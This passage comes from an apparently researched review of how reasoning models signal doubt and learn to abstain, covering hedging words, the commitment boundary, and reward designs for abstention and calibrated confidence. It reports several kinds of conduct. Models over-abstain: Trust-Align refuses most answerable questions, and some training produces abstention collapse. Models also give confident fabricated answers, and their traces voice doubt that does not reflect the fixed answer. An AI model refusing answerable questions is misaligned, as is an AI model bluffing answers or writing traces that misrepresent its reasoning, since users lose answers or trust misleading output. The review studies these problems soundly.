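Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, by contrast, usually introduced the word. Of 14 models whose base model did not use it, 13 used it after fine-tuning, at a median of 3.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The other model wrote "but" and "perhaps" very often instead. OLMo-3 is an open model series with checkpoints from many stages of training. Its rate rose from 0.04 to 4 per 1,000 tokens during mid-training, a late part of pretraining in which the developers included reasoning traces.

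Nyandwi and colleagues found a similar pattern in two versions of OLMo-3 that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The version fine-tuned for reasoning expressed doubt in 33% of its traces, compared with 1% for the version fine-tuned for chat. They measured doubt in general rather than the use of a single word.

Models can learn cautious phrases from their training traces and write them without being uncertain, which supports the learned-hedging explanation. For example, a model can learn that a sentence beginning "Wait" often follows a calculation, and then write such sentences whether or not the calculation is wrong. A newer model may also sound more doubtful than an older one only because its developers used different traces. The number of times a model writes "wait" is therefore poor evidence of how much it doubts its answer.

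A word learned by imitation can still be informative. People also learn "wait" from others, and they use it to point out real mistakes. To test whether a model does the same, Kou and colleagues gave it the beginning of a correct solution and, separately, a copy with one arithmetic error, then checked whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences.

| OLMo-3 7B | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps | Sensitivity | Criterion |
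|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47% | 20% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74% | 25% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

The base model already wrote "wait" more often after errors. Reinforcement learning made the model more ready to write it, as hedging would, but also better at placing the word where something was wrong.

Even a word this informative can be a weak warning. If one step in ten contained an error, a "wait" from the trained model would follow an error only about 24% of the time, compared with 21% for the base model. Most uses would still come after correct steps, so a system that abstained whenever the word appeared would decline many questions without good reason.

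The improvement also depended on the training. When OLMo-3's developers fine-tuned a model before applying reinforcement learning, the sensitivity of "wait" and similar words changed little, from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter model. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 512 correct traces that used "Wait" heavily, then applied reinforcement learning. The word disappeared while accuracy rose from 41% to 78%.

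The test with inserted errors covers only arithmetic, where the model can see the mistake in the text and check it by recalculating. It cannot check a forgotten date this way. The result is good evidence that a model can use an inherited word like "wait" to mark a faulty step, but it does not show that the model uses "wait" when it fails to remember a fact.

Kou and colleagues also found a reason to be careful with automated labels. In a set of 60 sentences, human experts judged that real revisions had become more common during OLMo-3's reinforcement learning, while one of two AI judges judged that they had become less common. This is a bigger concern for Nyandwi and colleagues' results on self-correction than for their results on doubt, because three other AI judges agreed well with GPT-4o about which traces contained doubt, but their agreement about self-correction varied more.

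### Doubt after the answer has settled

A phrase of doubt may also appear when the model is no longer likely to change its answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentence after which a model's answer stays the same, using three open models on mathematics, logic and science questions. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced the model to answer, and measured how probable that answer was.

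In most traces, the probability of the final answer rose suddenly, often within a single sentence, which the paper calls the commitment boundary. In one model, the largest rise was typically more than four times the second largest. The boundary's position varied mainly by model family. A Gemma 4 model often reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The answer changed little after the boundary.

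"Wait" and "but" were among the most common opening words on both sides of the boundary. No such word was consistently more common on one side in all three models, so readers cannot use these words to tell whether a model has settled on an answer. Before the boundary, the models sometimes switched away from a high-confidence answer, which is a real revision. After it, they often wrote similar phrases while rechecking an answer that did not change.

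The researchers checked the boundary by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and discarded the rest of the trace, the model kept its answer in 61% of cases. When they kept the whole trace and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its answer in 95%. Keeping the answer was easier in the second test because the original reasoning up to the boundary was intact. When they changed 50% of the numbers, the figures fell to 27% and 72%, so badly corrupted text after the boundary could still change some answers.

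These results add to the evidence that a trace need not reflect the computation that produces the answer. Scalena and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models' explanations did not match the process behind their answers. In one, researchers could read the final answer from hidden states before the trace mentioned it. A model may therefore write as though it is still weighing alternatives when its answer is largely fixed. A model can also note in its trace that a question lacks essential information and then give a definite answer anyway.

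A trace can still be useful if it does not record the computation faithfully. Ahtisham and colleagues found that models' explanations helped a classifier find errors, and they did not assume that the explanations described how the models had chosen their labels. Doubt can be a reliable sign of a hard question even if it plays no part in producing the answer.

The text after the boundary may matter more for abstention than these experiments suggest. Scalena and colleagues measured only which answer the model gave when forced to give one, and they point out that later steps might still adjust its confidence. They also kept only traces in which reasoning had improved the answer, so their results are little help in understanding doubt that follows a settled but wrong answer. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models' confidence generally improved along the trace, so a model could settle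 on its answer early and use the remaining steps to judge whether to give it. To test this, researchers would need to repeat the truncation test with "I don't know" as a permitted reply.

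## Training models to abstain

Researchers who train models themselves can start from one model, change the reward or the training examples, and measure how its abstentions change. Some of the resulting models learned to abstain mostly on questions they would have gotten wrong, while others abstained at nearly the same rate on questions they would have gotten right.

### Why guessing pays

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right therefore scores p on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing is never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever p is above 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves this for tests with right-or-wrong grading, whatever the test-taker believes about which answer is correct.

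The paper also explains why models have so much to guess about. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that after this first stage of training a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but rewarding only right answers gives it no reason to. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to give one author's birthday only if it knew it, the model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

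The proof concerns the best possible score, so it does not show how much real training suppresses abstention. In Tülu 3, for example, abstention fell by only a point or two during reinforcement learning. But a reward of this kind cannot explain why a model such as gpt-5-thinking-mini declines to answer half the questions on a factual test, so something else in its training probably favoured abstaining.

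Developers can change the incentive by giving abstention its own value. If a right answer earns R, an abstention A and a wrong answer W, answering pays on average when

p > (A − W) ÷ (R − W)

| Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays when the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% (never) |

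*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for abstaining controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards removed many wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. The reward determines how likely an answer should be to be correct before the model gives it, but the model still has to estimate that likelihood for each question. If its estimates are poor, a higher reward for abstaining only produces more refusals.

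### Selective and blanket caution

Many of these experiments use a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several responses to each question, and each response receives an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

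*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards under this method. The two-valued reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining. The three-valued reward differed only in giving 0 for abstaining. Suppose a model responds to a question once with a wrong answer and once with "I don't know". Under the two-valued reward, both responses score −1, so the model doesn't learn to prefer either. Under the three-valued reward, the abstention scores above the group average and becomes more likely. When the group also contains right answers, abstaining has a positive advantage only if wrong answers outnumber right ones, which is the 50% threshold again, estimated from the model's own attempts.

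The researchers also tried fine-tuning on examples. They sampled 256 responses to each training question, and if none was right, they replaced the correct answer with "I don't know". The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, which two chat models answered without retrieved documents.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
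| Two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| "I don't know" examples | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| Two-valued reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
| "I don't know" examples | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 46% |
| Three-valued reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |

After fine-tuning on examples, Llama declined nearly half the questions but was no more accurate than before on the ones it answered. This is almost exactly what we would expect if it had become equally cautious about every question. With the three-valued reward, Llama declined about as often, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose to 60%. Fine-tuning on examples made Qwen somewhat selective, but the three-valued reward made it more selective, and it also answered more questions.

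The version of Llama trained with two values answered every question, so it gives a rough idea of what the three-valued version withheld. If the two versions had the same knowledge, the three-valued one over-abstained modestly, giving up about 6 right answers per hundred questions while avoiding about 43 wrong ones.

Wei and colleagues credit the improvement to better recognition of what the model knows. But each row shows only one threshold, so the training may instead have taught the models to use a signal they already had. Their preliminary test provides some evidence for this, since Llama abstained more and made fewer errors before any training when they took the most common of several sampled responses.

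The three-valued reward does not guarantee that a model will abstain selectively. *KARL* (2026) reports that it can lead to "abstention collapse", in which the model abstains on nearly everything. This happens because abstaining always has a positive advantage in groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, however small its lead over a wrong answer. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so in a group of two abstentions and six wrong answers, each abstention receives an advantage of 1.73 whether abstaining earns 0 or −0.9. Such groups are common for hard questions and can push the model toward abstaining in general. Once all the responses in a group are abstentions, their rewards no longer differ and the model stops learning.

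Conversely, a reward that favours blanket refusal can produce selective refusals. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave 1 point for a right answer or an open admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. The safest policy under this reward is to decline every question (see the last row of the table of rewards). But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B this way, its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on one factual test and from 49.4% to 60.9% on graduate-level science.

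They also checked directly for over-abstention by testing the model with abstention forbidden, and found that it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. They explain that the easiest way to earn more reward while changing the model's behaviour as little as possible is to keep confident right answers and replace uncertain ones with abstentions. The policy a model learns therefore depends on its starting behaviour and how far training moves it, as well as on which policy would earn the most reward.

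### A case of a moved threshold

*DeclineCraft*, a benchmark released in October 2026, provides the clearest example of training that mainly changed the threshold. It contains 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft. The unanswerable ones concern features added to the game after the date of the documents supplied to the models. One asks how much protection copper horse armour gives, but the documents describe only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. A good response is to state that the information is missing.

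The researchers tested Trust-Align 3B, which its developers made by fine-tuning the chat model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to abstain. The researchers gave each model five retrieved passages per question.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions correctly declined | 35.7% | 89.3% |
| Answerable questions attempted | about 98% | 43.6% |
| Accuracy on all answerable questions | 49.1% | 22.7% |
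| Accuracy on those attempted | 50.3% | 52.2% |

The fine-tuned model declined 395 of the 700 answerable questions, so it improved less than the first row alone suggests. The base model had scored 43.2% on those 395, not far below its 49.1% on all 700 (a partly correct answer counts as half). It must therefore have scored about 57% on the 305 questions that the fine-tuned model attempted. This means the fine-tuned model was slightly more likely to decline questions that the base model got wrong, but its own score on the 305 was only 52.2%. Users lost more than half of the correct answers, and the answers they received were hardly more reliable than the base model's.

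A 7-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. It correctly declined 89.7% of the unanswerable questions, up from 57.0%, but attempted only 42.7% of the answerable ones. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was 57.4%, slightly below its base model's 60.5%.

Trust-Align was trained to answer only from the documents, whereas *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from memory. This difference can explain only a small part of the refusals. For 91% of the answerable questions, the five retrieved passages included the one containing the answer, so a model that followed the documents-only rule perfectly would have declined at most about 9% of the answerable questions, whereas Trust-Align declined 56%.

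A third model, Abstain-R1, learned to abstain through reinforcement learning and uses its own prompt. It correctly declined 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. The prompt accounted for most of this, since the untrained base model reached 75.7% and 75.9% with the same prompt. Training raised correct abstention by 12 points and lowered attempts by about 3, a much better exchange than Trust-Align's. Still, all three models stayed on or near other models' trade-off between declining unanswerable questions and attempting answerable ones.

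The Trust-Align models are not reasoning models, and these tests used retrieved documents. The results show that training can produce the pattern expected from learned hedging, but not that it did so in any commercial reasoning model.

### Rewards for honest confidence

A three-valued reward trains a model for one threshold. To improve discrimination at every threshold, researchers can instead have the model state a confidence with each answer and score that number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this reward:

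reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the stated confidence is q, the average penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.25 for stating either 50% or 90%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when exaggerating or understating one's confidence never improves the expected score.

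The reward also has to favor correct answers. If it were only the penalty, a model could avoid any loss by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. With the first term included, a model that accurately reports its probability p of being right gets an average reward of p², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 points for a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence.

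Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B separately on mathematics and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They compared their reward with the ordinary one, which rewards only correct answers. The table gives AUROC on the training task and average AUROC on other tasks.

| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA | Other tasks | Mathematics | Other tasks |
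|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Right answers only, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Right answers only, answer probability | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Right answers only, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Confidence reward, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Confidence reward after example analyses | – | – | 0.78 | 0.66 |

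With the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones no better than chance. The confidence reward raised AUROC to 0.69 on HotpotQA. Accuracy was almost the same (62.1%, against 63.0% with the ordinary reward), so an easier task cannot explain the gain. Unlike Trust-Align's fine-tuning, this training gave users a better basis for deciding which answers to withhold.

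On HotpotQA, however, the ordinary model's token probabilities already had an AUROC of 0.72. Much of the signal was there without the confidence reward, so the training may mainly have taught the model to state it. On other tasks, the trained model's stated confidence was better than any of the alternatives, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60 for token probabilities, which is stronger evidence that the training added something that transfers. After training on mathematics, the AUROC fell from 0.67 in that domain to 0.60 outside it. Fine-tuning on example analyses before reinforcement learning raised both figures but reduced accuracy on the other tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%.

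Part of the HotpotQA signal may come from noticing missing evidence rather than from self-assessment. The researchers had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so a model could predict many of its errors this way. The result also depends on the starting model. When Wang and colleagues applied a similar penalty to Qwen3-8B, an existing reasoning model, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve.

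Damani and colleagues then separated the effect of the reward from that of extra reasoning. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis and 0.03 with it. The reward thus improved calibration much more than reasoning about uncertainty did, though both helped. (They did not report AUROC for this comparison.)

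These models always gave an answer, so the study does not measure over-abstention. On tasks outside HotpotQA, average ECE fell from 0.46 with the ordinary reward to 0.21, which is still poor calibration. A rule that withheld answers below 70% confidence could therefore withhold far more or far fewer than its user intended.

### Acting on a flaw once the model has noticed it

Gu and colleagues trained models to decide whether a question gives enough information to answer it before trying to solve it. In their method, Judge-Then-Solve, the model first lists what the question provides and checks whether anything is missing, then writes "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and decline to answer. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 1,091 examples of this format, then used reinforcement learning on problems, mostly in mathematics, with and without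 missing information.

The reward has four parts. A response earns 1 point for following the format and 1 for acting on its own judgment. If it does both, it also receives a task reward:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound question | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Flawed question | – | 0 | 1 |

The fourth part ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 depending on the response's length, and applies only when the model fails. It favours shorter responses when the model failed to decline a flawed question and longer ones when it failed to solve a sound question.

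For a well-posed question, this reward scores abstaining below a wrong guess, so a model has no incentive to say "I don't know" when the problem is too hard or it can't recall a fact. The training therefore targets the ability to detect missing information in the question rather than self-knowledge.

The researchers measured over-abstention by counting the sound questions each model declined to answer. They tested two reasoning models on problems like those in training and on questions from other subjects, including history and medicine, and averaged the results. "Task reward only" means reinforcement learning without the required format.

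| Model and method | Flawed questions declined | Sound questions declined | Sound questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18.6% | 0% | 91.8% |
| Prompt to check first | 52.7% | 0.4% | 89.1% |
| Task reward only | 52.7% | 0.6% | 90.3% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 7.6% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 21.1% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Prompt to check first | 65.8% | 1.2% | 94.0% |
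| Task reward only | 63.6% | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4% | 5.3% | 93.4% |

After Judge-Then-Solve training, both models declined to answer more than 99% of the questions they had recognized as flawed, up from about 40% before. The required format explains much of this increase, because training rewarded the models for declining whenever they had written "unanswerable".

Most of the added refusals on sound questions replaced correct answers. R1-Distill declined 7.6% of these questions, and its share of correct answers fell by 5 points. The method also seems to have moved the threshold for answering more than it improved the models' ability to tell flawed questions from sound ones. Applying the sensitivity formula to refusals of flawed and sound questions gives R1-Distill a score of 2.7 with the prompt and 2.6 with either the task reward or Judge-Then-Solve. Qwen3 scores 2.7 with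 either the prompt or the task reward and 2.2 with Judge-Then-Solve. These estimates are rough when a rate is close to zero, but they show no sign of better discrimination than a simple prompt achieves. In a medical setting, the stricter threshold may still be worth the lost answers, as the researchers argue.

Models trained to abstain using the task reward showed less unproductive hesitation in their reasoning traces. On 450 hard but answerable mathematics problems, this hesitation fell by 40% for Qwen3 and 28% for R1-Distill, while the share of problems solved within eight attempts rose slightly. A model can therefore learn to decline more often while expressing less doubt in its reasoning.

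### Rewarding shorter reasoning

In September 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues tested a reward that discourages a model from reasoning on after it has noticed missing information. They had found that reasoning models often identified the gap within the first quarter of the trace and then kept going. Their reward is

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k) ÷ n

where n is the number of sentences in the trace and k is the position of the first one that says information is missing. Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer to a sound question or an abstention on a flawed one, and 0 otherwise. If the trace never mentions missing information, the last term is zero. A model that notices the gap in sentence 10 and stops at sentence 20 loses 0.25 points, and one that continues to sentence 100 loses 0.45.

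Researchers trained four reasoning models, three with about 4 billion parameters each and one with 8 billion, on a mix of about 60% flawed and 40% sound questions. Correct abstention rose by 14.7% on average, reasoning traces became 44% shorter, and accuracy on sound questions fell by about 3 points.

The shorter reasoning probably did not cause the increase in abstention. The researchers also trained the models with a reward for accuracy alone, which barely shortened the traces on flawed questions (from 1,261 to 1,170 tokens). The next table compares the three smaller models on AbstentionBench, leaving out questions of opinion and questions with false premises.

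| Reward | Flawed questions declined | Sound questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69% | 72% |
| Accuracy only | 85% | 69% |
| Accuracy and a penalty for length | 84% | 64% |
| Accuracy and a penalty for reasoning past the gap | 77% | 72% |

All three rewards gave credit for declining flawed questions, which seems to have been enough to raise abstention. Penalizing the reasoning after the gap raised abstention less than rewarding accuracy alone did, but it preserved accuracy on sound questions. A plain length penalty reduced accuracy the most, perhaps because it also cut short the reasoning that sound problems needed.

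The researchers report a direct rate of over-abstention for only one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. After training with their reward, it correctly declined 83.4% of flawed questions, up from 79.4%, and wrongly declined 18.4% of sound ones. They do not report how often it wrongly declined sound questions before training, so the 4-point gain could reflect better detection of flaws or a greater tendency to decline any question.
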